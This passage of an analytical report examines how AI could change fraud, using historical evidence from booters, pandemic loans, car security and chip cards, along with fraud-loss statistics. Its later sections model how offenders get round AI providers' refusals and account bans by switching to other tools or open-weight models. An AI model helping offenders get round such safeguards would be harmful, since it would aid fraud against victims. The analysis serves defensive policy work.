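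Robocalls, automated phone calls that usually play a recorded message, are a weaker case. Internet calling made them very cheap and made it easy to display a false number, but prices fell gradually and in many countries at once, so the change has no clear starting date or obvious comparison group. Counts of robocalls also mix scams with legal sales calls and appointment reminders. Phone companies have responded by blocking suspicious calls and verifying callers' numbers. The case is still useful for thinking about the separate stages of a scam. A recording can reach millions of people, but it can't hold a conversation, so scammers still needed staff to talk to anyone who responded. AI voices could remove the need for those staff.

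### Denial-of-service attacks for hire

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) reports that a month's subscription typically cost $10 to $20 and was enough to knock a home internet connection or an unprotected website offline. Booters let people with little technical skill launch these attacks, much as AI might let them commit fraud.

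Collier and colleagues counted attacks using decoy machines that attackers unknowingly recruited. Between June 2016 and April 2019, attacks had an underlying growth rate of about 1% a week, or roughly 68% a year. Much of this growth came from a method that greatly multiplied the traffic an attacker could generate. The same method spread in attacks on Chinese targets, but it largely replaced an older method there, and the total number of attacks stayed flat. So one technical improvement may have added many attacks in some countries and few or none in another.

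The study's main evidence concerns what happened when police and others acted against the sellers.

| Event | Fall in weekly attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack network, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
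| FBI seizes 15 booter web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers first looked for unusual dips in attacks and then matched them to events, which makes coincidental matches more likely. But the attacks recorded in the running totals on booters' own websites fell at the same times. The pattern across countries also makes sense. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on US targets fell by 24%, while attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled, presumably in retaliation.

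None of the drops in attacks lasted. A 32% drop for ten weeks prevents only about 6% of a year's attacks. The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that attacks fell by 20% to 40% after a wave of closures in December 2022 but recovered in about six weeks, and that a second wave in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect.

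The study's best comparison is between attacks on UK and US targets during a police advertising campaign. For about six months from December 2017, British police bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing, while attacks on US targets continued to rise. Even here, the researchers counted attacks rather than losses, so the comparison is of little use for estimating how much damage cheaper attacks caused.

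### Pandemic business loans

The US Paycheck Protection Program lent $793 billion to small businesses between April 2020 and May 2021. Online lenders known as fintechs, which relied heavily on automated applications, made under 5% of the loans in the first round but over 80% by the end. Dishonest applicants could use them to apply quickly, without an existing relationship with a bank.

*Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2023) lists warning signs such as unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay, and staff numbers that didn't match those on another government application. It also reports, for example, 938 loans of exactly $20,000 each for crop farming in downtown Chicago. *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (2022), given to Congress, reports that the main measures flagged 1.41 million loans worth $64.2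 billion, about 12% of the loans and 8% of the money. A broader count reached $117.3 billion.

These flags are not proof of fraud, and some fintechs disputed the data and methods, according to McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*. But the flags have some independent support, because flagged borrowers, and fintech borrowers in general, were more likely than others to have a felony record.

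Griffin estimated that fintech loans were 6.5 times as likely to be fraudulent as other loans. The university reports that the ratio for red flags was three when the study was first released, so the size of the gap seems to depend on how the researchers measure it. Neither ratio measures uplift, because some dishonest applicants would have tried a bank if there had been no fintechs, and some of them would have succeeded. The researchers adjusted for differences between borrowers and loans, but they couldn't observe who intended to lie.

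Automation alone doesn't explain the gap. Square and Intuit were also online lenders, but they had among the lowest rates of suspicious loans, probably because they already knew many of their customers. Other fintechs knew few of theirs and had little reason to check applicants closely, since lenders earned a fee on each loan. The four largest earned about $1 billion each.

The rate of suspicious fintech lending quadrupled between the start and end of the programme. Lenders with high rates early on made more loans later, and their rates rose further. Griffin found that the authorities had prosecuted fewer than one in 10,000 of the flagged loans and forgiven over 90%. Losses grew faster in this case than in any of the others, and defenders also did the least.

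### How thieves respond to prices

Economists have also directly measured how crime responds to its rewards. *The Changing Returns to Crime* (Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin, 2019) tested whether thieves steal more of a good when its price rises. The study matched London police counts of stolen items from 2002 to 2012 with shop prices for 44 types of goods, including bicycles, phones and alcohol. It followed each good over time and removed seasonal patterns and changes that affected all goods, so each good served as a comparison for the others.

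The estimated elasticity of thefts with respect to price was 0.35, so a 10% rise in price led to about 3.5% more thefts. (The paper's conclusion mistakenly puts the increase at "just over a third".) The standard error of 0.14 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.62. About half of the response came in the same month as the price change, and nearly all of it came within three months. This speed makes other explanations less likely, because owners don't usually change their security or possessions that fast.

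A household survey, which doesn't depend on police records, gave similar though less precise elasticities of 0.42 for crimes that victims had reported to the police and 0.52 for all crimes. This suggests that the result isn't just due to victims reporting more thefts when the stolen goods are worth more.

Metal theft responded much more strongly to price. World markets set the price of scrap, so conditions in London can't have driven both prices and thefts. The elasticity of thefts with respect to the scrap price was about 1.5 for all metals and 1.8 for copper. Copper prices rose by 14% a year over the decade, and copper thefts by 27%. Scrap is easy to sell and hard to trace, which may explain some of the difference from other goods. Draca and colleagues also had the prices that scrap dealers paid, whereas shop prices are only a rough guide to what a thief gets for a stolen bicycle, so the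 0.35 for ordinary goods could be too low.

It could also overstate the effect on total crime, because a thief who switches from CD players to phones changes the count for each good but adds no crime. The researchers therefore compared total thefts of the 44 goods with an index of their prices, and found an elasticity of 0.41 after controlling for wages and unemployment. Higher prices thus seem to cause some additional thefts, although the data cover only one city over ten years.

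### From rewards to costs

These elasticities describe responses to higher rewards, while AI often works by cutting costs. If offenders treat a dollar saved like an extra dollar gained, then a cost cut has the same effect as a percentage rise in revenue equal to

**percentage cut in cost × (cost ÷ revenue)**

For the hypothetical fraudster introduced earlier, costs were 70% of revenue, so a 90% cut in costs adds as much profit as a 63% rise in revenue. If the elasticity of thefts with respect to revenue is a constant e, the number of thefts is multiplied by 1.63 to the power e.

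| Elasticity of thefts with respect to reward | Where it comes from | Rise in thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Low end for ordinary goods | 4% |
| 0.35 | Central estimate for ordinary goods | 19% |
| 0.62 | High end for ordinary goods | 35% |
| 1.5 | All metals | 108% |

The choice between the estimates for ordinary goods and metals matters more here than the statistical uncertainty in either. Fraud may be more like metal theft if offenders can easily move the money, and more like ordinary theft if cashing out is difficult. All of these figures also extrapolate beyond the evidence, because goods prices rarely changed by as much as 63% in a few months, and newcomers to fraud may take years to arrive.

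The estimates are still a useful check on invented numbers. In the hypothetical example where the thresholds for going into fraud were spread evenly, a 10% rise in revenue would have brought in 36% more offenders, ten times the response that Draca and colleagues found for ordinary goods. The difference may be because real thieves have lower costs relative to their revenue than the hypothetical fraudster, or because fewer people are close to becoming thieves.

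A larger take per theft raises losses both directly and by leading offenders to steal more often. If the number of thefts has an elasticity of 0.35 with respect to the take, a 10% higher take raises total losses by about 14%. A cost cut worth the same to offenders raises losses only by increasing the number of thefts.

### Why attempts rose more than losses

| Case | Change in cost | Change in volume | Losses | Defenders' response |
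|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | Cheap digital printing, mostly from 1995 to 1998 | Passed notes up about a third relative to circulation, 1990–2007 | $80 million in 2011, more than double 2003 | Redesigned notes, more careful checking |
| Spam | Sending almost free; puzzle-solving 90% cheaper, 2007–2009 | About 100 billion messages a day by 2012 | About $200 million a year in revenue; no earlier figure for comparison | Filters, account closures, network takedowns |
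| Robocalls | Gradual fall in the price of calls | No clean count of scam calls | No clean estimate | Call blocking, number verification |
| Booters | Attacks for $10–$20 a month; no dated fall in price | Up about 1% a week, 2016–2019 | Not measured | Arrests and closures, with temporary effects |
| Pandemic loans | Quick online applications with few checks | Suspicious fintech lending up fourfold in about a year | $64 billion to $117 billion in suspicious loans | Weak checks, few prosecutions |

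Losses usually grow more slowly than attempts because of the falling returns described earlier. If a spammer sends 100 times as many messages and average revenue per message falls by 98%, total revenue only doubles. Filters make returns fall faster because they can block a million copies of a message almost as easily as one.

The pandemic loans were different because later applications faced no tougher checks than earlier ones, and the government kept supplying money. An estimator should ask whether extra attempts would succeed as often as existing ones. If they would, losses can grow as fast as attempts. If banks or platforms tighten their checks as volume rises, an estimate of the increase in losses based on the number of attempts will be far too high.

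### Cases chosen because crime rose

People remember spam and robocalls because they became a nuisance, but few people write about technologies that could have increased crime and didn't. Suppose 20 technologies each made some crime cheaper, and five of them doubled that crime while the other 15 had no effect. The average increase would be 25%, but a researcher who studied only the five that became famous for doubling crime would estimate 100%.

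On the other hand, relying on well-documented crimes may understate how much crime rose. Counterfeiting records are unusually good because the law requires everyone to hand fake notes to the Secret Service. An agency that can collect such records can also organise a defence, so well-documented crimes may be the ones that defenders were best able to contain. Frauds against individuals, which victims often don't report, may have grown more without leaving a usable record.

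The London study largely avoids both problems because it included goods regardless of how thefts of them had changed. Prices of audio-visual goods, for instance, fell by about 8% a year, and thefts of them fell too. Its elasticities are therefore a better starting point for an estimate than the average of the famous cases, even though theft resembles fraud less than spam does.

### How AI differs

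Past cases could understate the effect of AI on fraud, because earlier technologies helped with fewer stages of a crime. Colour printers helped counterfeiters make fake notes, but the counterfeiters still had to hand them to shopkeepers. Bulk email helped spammers contact people, but not persuade them one by one. AI can help with all of research, false identities and conversation, so the stage that limited an earlier crime may not limit AI-assisted fraud.

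AI is also still improving. Digital printing became the main way to counterfeit small notes within about four years, and a government that redesigned its currency every seven to ten years could more or less keep up. AI models change within months, so defenders may still be adapting to one version when offenders adopt the next. An elasticity based on a single price change has to be applied again each time the cost of fraud falls, and an estimate should specify which generation of models it covers.

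On the other hand, banks, phone companies and email providers can use AI to detect fraud, whereas a shopkeeper had little use for a colour printer. If these companies adopt AI as quickly as offenders do, past cases could overstate its effect. One reason to doubt this is that the pandemic lenders had plenty of automation, but many used it to lend faster rather than to check applicants, because they earned fees for approving loans and taxpayers bore the losses.

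## How much friction reduces fraud, and how much moves elsewhere

Car theft provides some of the best evidence on how much crime falls when it becomes harder to commit, and how much of it moves to easier targets. Governments keep records of the cars at risk as well as the cars stolen, and several countries required new security devices on some cars but not others. Fraud researchers rarely have either advantage.

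### Steering locks

British car makers agreed with the government to fit steering locks to all new cars from 1971. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) reports that new cars' share of vehicle thefts fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. Over the same period, older cars' risk of theft nearly doubled, and total vehicle thefts rose by 42%. West Germany had required locks on all cars, old and new, and on most motorcycles by mid-1962. Its vehicle thefts were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960.

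The German rule probably worked better because it left thieves with fewer unprotected vehicles. But the two countries acted a decade apart, and British thefts might have risen anyway, so displacement may not explain all of the extra risk to older cars.

Webb also corrects an earlier estimate that German car thefts had fallen by 63%. The 1960 figure included motorcycles, but the 1963 figure did not. A change in how an agency classifies fraud could produce a similarly large drop in recorded fraud even if fraud had not fallen.

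### Engine immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser prevents a car from starting without its key. The EU required one in every new car from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with the device rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) studies thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. The models got the device in different years, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effects of a car's age and general trends in theft.

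They report that the device reduced the risk of theft by 72%, that the risk to cars without it rose by 26%, and that the net reduction was 46%. These figures are coefficients from a regression on the logarithm of the theft rate, which approximate percentage changes only when they are small. The exact change is e^coefficient − 1, which gives a reduction of about 51%, a rise of about 30%, and a net reduction of about 37%.

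| Comparison | Coefficient | Exact change in theft rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with the device, compared with cars without it at the same time | −0.72 | −51% |
| Cars without it, after protected cars came on the market | +0.26 | +30% |
| Cars with it, compared with unprotected cars before that | −0.46 | −37% |

The converted figures fit the raw data better, since theft rates were about 50% lower for cars with the device. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports a net reduction of 40%, which is also close to the converted figures.

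The net figure applies once every car has the device. Until then, total thefts depend on the share of cars that have it. If all cars started with the same risk and the averages in the table applied, total thefts would fall by only about 4% with immobilisers in half of all cars, and by about 24% with immobilisers in 80%. These totals are only illustrative because the 30% increase for unprotected cars is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 67%.

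Evidence from other countries fits this pattern. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016) examined seven countries and found that vehicle thefts fell by 34% to 46% in the five years after half of all vehicles had immobilisers. Before then, trends varied widely. Australian thefts kept rising until 2001, probably because thieves still had plenty of older cars to steal and other pressures were pushing crime up.

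Immobilisers don't account for the whole decline. In England and Wales, vehicle thefts had already fallen by a third in the five years before half of vehicles had the device. Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the total fall there to immobilisers. Farrell and Brown (2016), in *On the Origins of the Crime Drop*, argue that security began reducing theft earlier, because manufacturers had started to protect some high-risk cars in the mid-1980s.

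The police did not solve a noticeably larger share of vehicle crimes over the same period. Immobilisers therefore seem to have worked by making vehicles harder to steal and attempts less likely to succeed, without changing the risk of punishment. This is encouraging for fraud prevention, where the risk of punishment is tiny and hard to raise.

### Casual thieves and professionals

The effect of immobilisers varied greatly with the price of the car. After the same conversion, van Ours and Vollaard's estimates imply that thefts fell by about half for the two cheapest classes and by a little under 30% for mid-range cars. The estimate for executive cars was a 15% fall, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, although these cars had started with about four times the theft rate of the smallest ones. Dutch investigators thought that joyriders and people who wanted to get home tended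 to take cheap cars, while professionals stole expensive ones to sell.

Similarly, Webb found that after Britain introduced steering locks, the share of stolen cars that the police never recovered gradually rose, which suggests that theft for profit was replacing theft for temporary use. Morgan and colleagues add that some of the remaining thieves turned to burglary or robbery to get car keys. Both crimes do more harm than taking a parked car, so a count of stolen cars overstates the benefit.

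Nearly everyone who commits fraud wants money, so fraud has no real equivalent of the joyrider, but some fraudsters are beginners or part-timers who might give up at a small obstacle. How much losses fall when they quit depends on how much they steal. Suppose casual offenders make up 80% of fraudsters but take only 20% of the money. A measure that stops half of them and 5% of the organised offenders would reduce the number of fraudsters by 41% and losses by 14%.

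### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is the fullest review of displacement. It covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which contained more than 570 checks for displacement. The evaluations found displacement in 26% of those checks. In 27%, they found a spillover benefit, where crime also fell among targets the measure didn't cover. Spillovers can occur because offenders don't know exactly where a measure applies and avoid more targets than they need to.

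These percentages are shares of checks, so the 26% is not the share of prevented crime that moved elsewhere. Only 13 of the studies allowed researchers to compare how much crime moved to another place with how much was prevented. In those studies, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented. A later review of larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), found no significant overall evidence of either displacement or spillover benefits.

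For online fraud, the breakdown by type in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* is more useful than the total.

| What offenders changed | Checks | Found displacement | Found spillover benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Nearly half of the checks were for crime moving to another place, and those accounted for most of the spillover benefits. The other 300 checks found displacement 28% of the time and spillover benefits 17% of the time. These figures are less reassuring than the overall ones, but they are a better guide to fraud because a scammer who loses access to one website doesn't have to travel to an unfamiliar neighbourhood.

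The Center also warns that some displacement is undetectable, and gives internet fraud as an example. A burglar who switched to online scams would probably just appear to have stopped burgling. Still, fraud doesn't always move. After Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, cheque fraud fell greatly, and researchers who examined a range of other crimes found no evidence that offenders had switched to them.

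Offenders who move usually choose targets and methods they already know, and career criminals are more likely to move than opportunists. This can help an estimator decide where to look for displaced crime. For example, a gang that loses one way of collecting payments will probably try another before it takes up burglary.

### Chip cards

A chip card produces a new code for each payment, so a thief who copies its data can't easily make a working duplicate. In the profit formula, the chip lowers the success rate of counterfeit-card fraud. Chips worked very well in Australia and France, where counterfeit fraud in 2021 was about $1 in every $100,000 of in-person card spending (0.1 basis points), according to *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025).

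Chips in payment cards greatly reduced face-to-face counterfeiting in the United Kingdom, France and Australia, but overall card fraud didn't decline dramatically, according to a review described in King (2019). The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta reported that fraud had moved from credit to debit cards, from shops to remote payments, and across borders. Sullivan (2013) likewise found that fraud in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had moved to channels with weaker security.

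The United States started adopting chips later, in 2015. Its figures at first seem to show almost complete displacement. The Federal Reserve (2018) published these fraud rates for all payment cards.

| Payment | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 12.17 basis points | 9.34 basis points | −23% |
| Remote | 15.45 basis points | 18.71 basis points | +21% |

The overall rate was nearly flat. But remote fraud may have been rising for other reasons, which a comparison of two years can't show. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) provides a longer series for debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Their remote fraud rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before chips were common, and then rose by less than 2 basis points more by 2017. For these cards, the earlier trend alone could explain the whole increase after 2015.

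Hayashi suggests two reasons why the US had no surge in remote fraud. American shops and banks already had fairly good tools against it by 2015, and American cards kept their magnetic stripes, which thieves could still copy, so thieves had less reason to switch to remote fraud. Counterfeit fraud on the same debit networks fell from 9.0 basis points in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017 but was back at 9.1 in 2021. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) reports a rate of 8.0 for 2023. Low displacement can therefore mean that a measure did too little to make offenders leave.

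The overall fraud rate also changes with how people shop. Between 2011 and 2021, remote payments grew from 33% to 61% of debit spending on these networks. If fraud had stayed at 10 basis points in person and 17 remotely throughout, the overall rate would still have risen from 12.3 to 14.3 basis points, about 16%, without any offender changing behaviour. Measuring displacement therefore requires comparing the fraud rate in each channel with its earlier trend.

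Displaced fraud can also be reduced where it moves. Starting in the mid-2010s, Australia and France lowered their remote fraud rates with stronger identity checks and real-time monitoring, but these were a second set of controls, added many years after chip cards.

### Checks and delays on payments

In authorised push payment fraud, an offender tricks the victim into sending a bank transfer. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, argue that banks should slow risky payments so that staff have time to intervene. They point to the United Kingdom, where banks had invested in detecting and interrupting suspicious transfers. The number of these frauds there fell by 20% in 2024, but losses fell by only 2%, to just over £450 million.

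The average loss per case must therefore have risen by more than a fifth. The banks may have mostly stopped small frauds, or offenders may have targeted richer victims. A bank that reported only the number of cases would appear ten times as successful as one that reported the money lost. The figures also have no comparison group and leave out any fraud that moved to other payment methods, so neither fall measures the net effect of the controls. Jagtiani and colleagues suggest that added friction could prevent more losses than perfect prediction, but they don't test this.

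A delay lowers the success rate if the victim has second thoughts or the bank investigates in time. It should help most against scams that depend on panic, such as a call from a supposed relative in trouble, and less against romance scams, because a victim who has trusted someone for months may still trust them after the delay.

The same approach can be used to classify other controls before looking at any results.

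| Control | Main term it changes | Where displaced fraud might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on payment cards | Success rate of counterfeit cards | Remote payments, foreign shops, cards without chips |
| Payment delays | Success rate | Faster payment methods, larger thefts |
| Payee-name checks, which warn a customer if the name and account don't match | Success rate | Scams where the victim expects to pay a stranger |
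| Sender registration, which restricts who can send texts under a company's name | Cost of a false identity | Phone calls, messaging apps, ordinary numbers |
| Identity checks on tax refunds | Success rate of false claims | Loans or benefits in the same stolen name |

Sender registration can also lower scammers' success rate, if they have to use a number that looks less trustworthy than a bank's name. An evaluation that counts only fraudulent texts would miss any move to phone calls, and one that counts only false tax claims would miss stolen identities used to borrow money instead.

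Friction also burdens honest people. Van Ours and Vollaard note that with an immobiliser, a driver only has to take out the key. Their published study estimates that preventing one theft requires fitting 34 cars with a €50 device, for a total of €1,700, which is well below most estimates of the social cost of a car theft. Payment checks are less convenient. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank in which 90% of the fraud alerts that investigators review are for legitimate payments.

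Decoy victims, such as the AI agents described earlier, avoid this problem. In the model by Satyam and colleagues, scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys make up a large enough share of the people scammers talk to. Scammers who screen more carefully to avoid decoys also turn away some real victims. This is a simulation rather than a field trial, but decoys would affect scammers whichever AI model they used.

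### What a safeguard costs an offender

A refusal or an account ban by a single AI provider doesn't have that advantage. It resembles a steering lock on one make of car. An offender who runs into it can persist with the same tool, switch to another tool, do the work by hand or give up. If the offender picks the cheapest of these, then

**profit lost per attempt = the smallest of: cost of persisting, cost of switching, profit per attempt**

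The cost of switching, per attempt, includes any difference in price, any loss from a lower success rate, and the time needed to switch, spread over the attempts that follow. Doing the work by hand also counts as switching, so a safeguard can never cost the offender more than switching to the next-best alternative would.

The hypothetical fraudster introduced earlier brings in $5 per attempt on average and keeps $1.40 after costs and the expected penalty. Suppose a new safeguard on the fraudster's AI tool would add $3 to the cost of each attempt. With no alternative, the fraudster would lose $1.60 per attempt and stop. But if another tool does the same job for $1 more than the first tool cost before the safeguard, the fraudster can switch and still make 40 cents per attempt, so the safeguard adds only $1 of friction.

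An extra dollar of cost per attempt still matters to a fraudster who makes only $1.40 on each one. At 10,000 attempts a year, their annual profit would fall from $14,000 to $4,000, and they would quit if they could earn more than $4,000 elsewhere. A syndicate that makes $10 per attempt would lose only a tenth of its profit.

We can use the elasticities from the London theft study to roughly estimate the effect across many offenders, again treating a dollar of extra cost like a dollar of lost revenue.

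| Added cost per attempt | Equivalent fall in revenue | Fall in thefts, elasticity of 0.35 | Fall in thefts, elasticity of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3, ignoring the substitute | 60% | 27% | 75% |
| $1, after switching | 20% | 8% | 28% |

Ignoring the substitute would make the safeguard look about three times as effective as it is. The elasticities come from thefts of goods and metal, so the ratio between the rows is more informative than the percentages.

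The quality of the substitute matters as much as its price, and even a slightly worse substitute can make a safeguard much more valuable. Suppose the other tool also lowers the success rate from 0.1% to 0.09%. At $5,000 per victim, the fraudster loses another 50 cents per attempt. Switching then costs $1.50 per attempt in total, which is more than the fraudster's whole profit, so the fraud stops.

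Like the cost of building a phishing tool, one-off switching costs add most to the cost per attempt for small offenders. If finding and learning a new tool takes time worth $200, that adds 2 cents per attempt for someone who makes 10,000 attempts, but $4 for a beginner who makes 50. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a Europol report of criminals willing to pay $16,000 for custom deepfake services, which is less than 2 cents per attempt over a million attempts but $160 over 100. The best argument for safeguards that a determined group could overcome is that these safeguards may still keep out many people who would otherwise have tried fraud. The argument is weaker if beginners can buy a cheap ready-made service.

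### How good the substitutes are

The British steering locks suggest that when only some providers have strong safeguards, fraud involving their models falls, as thefts of new cars did, while fraud involving other models rises. If all the leading providers adopt similar safeguards, as with the German rule for all vehicles, the next-best tool gets worse and each safeguard becomes more valuable.

Open-weight models limit how much fraud this friction can prevent. The best of them are only months behind the best closed models, and once people have downloaded a model, its provider can't recall it or ban them from using it. The UK AI Security Institute notes that companies are also compressing models to run on smartphones, and sometimes releasing them openly. Car immobilisers became more effective across the whole fleet as unprotected cars were scrapped. Models don't wear out, so old unprotected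 ones can stay in use.

Delaying offenders' access to better models can still reduce losses. Suppose better models would raise annual fraud losses by $12 million each year. If safeguards on the newest models keep offenders three months behind, annual losses would be about $3 million lower. This applies only to frauds that benefit from the newest models. The safeguards cause no delay for tasks that older models already do well enough, such as translating a message or keeping up a friendly chat. Small altered models have already produced ready-to-use fraud material in tests, so refusing to write a scam email probably hinders offenders very little. Safeguards on convincing live video, or on agents that run a whole scam by themselves, could hinder them more if the open substitutes are noticeably worse.

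Safeguards may displace less crime when offenders can't see them. Van Ours and Vollaard explain that security thieves can't see may also protect cars without it, because it makes every theft less promising. Dutch thieves could often guess which cars had immobilisers from their age and number plates, and turned to the others. When an AI tool refuses a request, the offender knows at once to try another tool. Quiet monitoring that leads to action against an offender's bank accounts or websites gives no such warning. It could make offenders warier of AI tools in general, although nobody has measured this effect.

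### What banned accounts show

Providers' reports on the scam networks they have banned, such as OpenAI's accounts of the Cambodian operations described earlier, are good evidence of how some offenders use AI. But they cover only the use that a provider detected on its own service, so they can't show how much AI-involved fraud there is or how much the bans prevented.

Suppose a provider bans 1,000 scam accounts in a year. If it detects half of such accounts, there were 2,000 in total, and if it detects 5%, there were 20,000. If the number of bans doubles the next year, there may be twice as many scammers, or the provider may have become twice as good at finding them. Offenders who move to an open-weight model disappear from the provider's reports, just as they would if they had given up.

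Bans also take time to have an effect, and the effect may fade quickly. The speed of detection matters more to an offender than the total number of bans. If a group replaces a $20 account after every 1,000 attempts, bans cost it 2 cents per attempt. If the provider detects the group after ten attempts, the cost rises to $2 per attempt, which may be enough to make the group switch tools.

Estimating how much fraud a ban prevented requires knowing what the banned group did afterwards. OpenAI has reported that large scam centres often adapt and start again, and shutdowns of denial-of-service sellers reduced attacks only for weeks. If a ban halts an operation for two weeks and it then returns to full strength, the ban prevents at most about 4% of that operation's yearly thefts. Providers also need to track who comes back, because ten bans could involve ten different offenders or the same one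 each time.

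## What fraud statistics can show about AI's effect so far

If AI raises fraud losses by 20%, the added losses in dollars depend on how much fraud there was already. Published yearly totals range from under $20 billion to about $500 billion, mostly because they cover different places and count different costs. These statistics might also show how much AI has increased fraud since 2022, but so much else has changed since then that AI's effect is hard to isolate.

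### How much money fraud takes

American consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. That is 27% more than the $12.5 billion that AARP, an organisation for older Americans, cites for 2024. An FTC press release (2026) rounds the increase to about 25%.

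The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives total reported losses of $20.9 billion for 2025, up 26% from the previous year, based on about a million complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI classes $17.7 billion of this as fraud. Its figures include businesses, whereas the FTC's cover consumers. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because IC3 supplies reports to the FTC's database.

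Surveys also reach victims who never filed a complaint. Gallup surveyed more than 5,100 US adults for *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) and estimated that 15 million Americans, or 6% of adults, were scam victims in 2025.

Two other estimates include much more than stolen money. *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, written for the UK Home Office by Cornwell and Watkins (2026), puts the cost of fraud in England and Wales at £14.4 billion. *Global Cybercrime Damages*, written for the research organisation GovAI by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

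| Source | Whose losses | What the total includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | US consumers, 2025 | Reported fraud losses | $15.9 billion |
| FBI | Mostly US individuals and businesses, 2025 | Reported losses from online crime | $20.9 billion |
| Gallup | US adults, 2025 | Scam losses estimated from a survey | $68 billion |
| Cornwell and Watkins | Individuals and businesses in England and Wales, year to March 2024 | Stolen money, prevention, harm to victims, policing | £14.4 billion |
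| Lukosiute and colleagues | The world, per year | Stolen money, clean-up and defence, including for hacking | $500 billion |

### Why the totals differ

Most victims don't report fraud to the authorities. The FTC cites research in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. In a poll that ASIS International describes, 15% of scam victims said they had reported the scam to federal law enforcement. In England and Wales, about 14% of fraud reaches the police or the national reporting service.

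The FTC estimates that, after adjusting for under-reporting, consumers' losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times what they reported. Dividing reported losses by the reporting rate would overstate the total if, as seems probable, people who lose a fortune are more likely to complain than people who lose $50. Lukosiute and colleagues note that only about 256,000 of the FBI's 860,000 complaints in 2024 involved an actual loss, which works out at about $65,000 each. Gallup found an average loss of $5,578, and 56% of the scams in its survey cost the victim $500 or less. Multiplying the FBI's total by ten would assume that victims who didn't complain lost as much as those who did.

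Gallup's $68 billion estimate is therefore a better starting point for US consumers, but it depends heavily on a few respondents. About 300 respondents would have been victims in 2025, and each respondent represents roughly 50,000 adults. One more respondent with a $500,000 loss would have added about $25 billion to the estimate.

Large losses cause the opposite problem in the British figures. Cornwell and Watkins used a survey that sorts losses into bands, and they counted every loss above £40,000 as £60,000. This keeps a few extreme cases from dominating the total, but it also means the estimate wouldn't change if AI helped scammers take £500,000 from people who would otherwise have lost £60,000. In the US, the FTC attributes the growth in reported losses largely to a sharp increase in the number of people losing $100,000 or more.

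Only £3.2 billion of the £14.4 billion is money that individuals lost to fraudsters. Another £5.0 billion was spent, mostly by businesses, on preventing fraud. Emotional harm to individuals accounts for £1.9 billion, and the rest includes lost work, health care, policing and losses to businesses. An estimator who applied a 20% increase in thefts to the full £14.4 billion would be assuming that banks also spend 20% more on prevention, which they may not do.

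The $500 billion is the sum of three rounded figures: about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs to businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence. For businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues started from a UK survey in which 43% of businesses experienced a breach or attack, 16% of those suffered a bad outcome, and the worst incident cost those affected an average of £8,260. That works out to about $726 per business. They tripled this to allow for other incidents, multiplied it by 1.4 million businesses, then scaled the result up to the whole UK economy and the world.

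They acknowledge that the tripling is a guess. If only the worst incident were costly, the global figure for businesses would be about $60 billion. If an average affected business's roughly 20 attacks a year were all equally costly, it would be about $1.2 trillion. They think the truth is closer to the low end, which seems right, but the choice of multiplier changes the estimate far more than any plausible effect of AI would.

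The estimate for individuals uses a survey of about 10,000 US adults that Breen and colleagues conducted in 2020, which found an average loss of $49 per adult from six types of cybercrime. Adjusting for inflation, dividing by the six types' share of all cybercrime, and multiplying by the adult population gives about $55 billion for the US, or $208 billion for the world if losses are proportional to GDP. The US figure is reassuringly close to Gallup's. However, the calculation uses a share of 30%, from 2019 complaints, while the report's own table gives 14% for 2024. Using 14% would raise the global figure for individuals to about $450 billion and the total to about $750 billion, which is still within the published interval.

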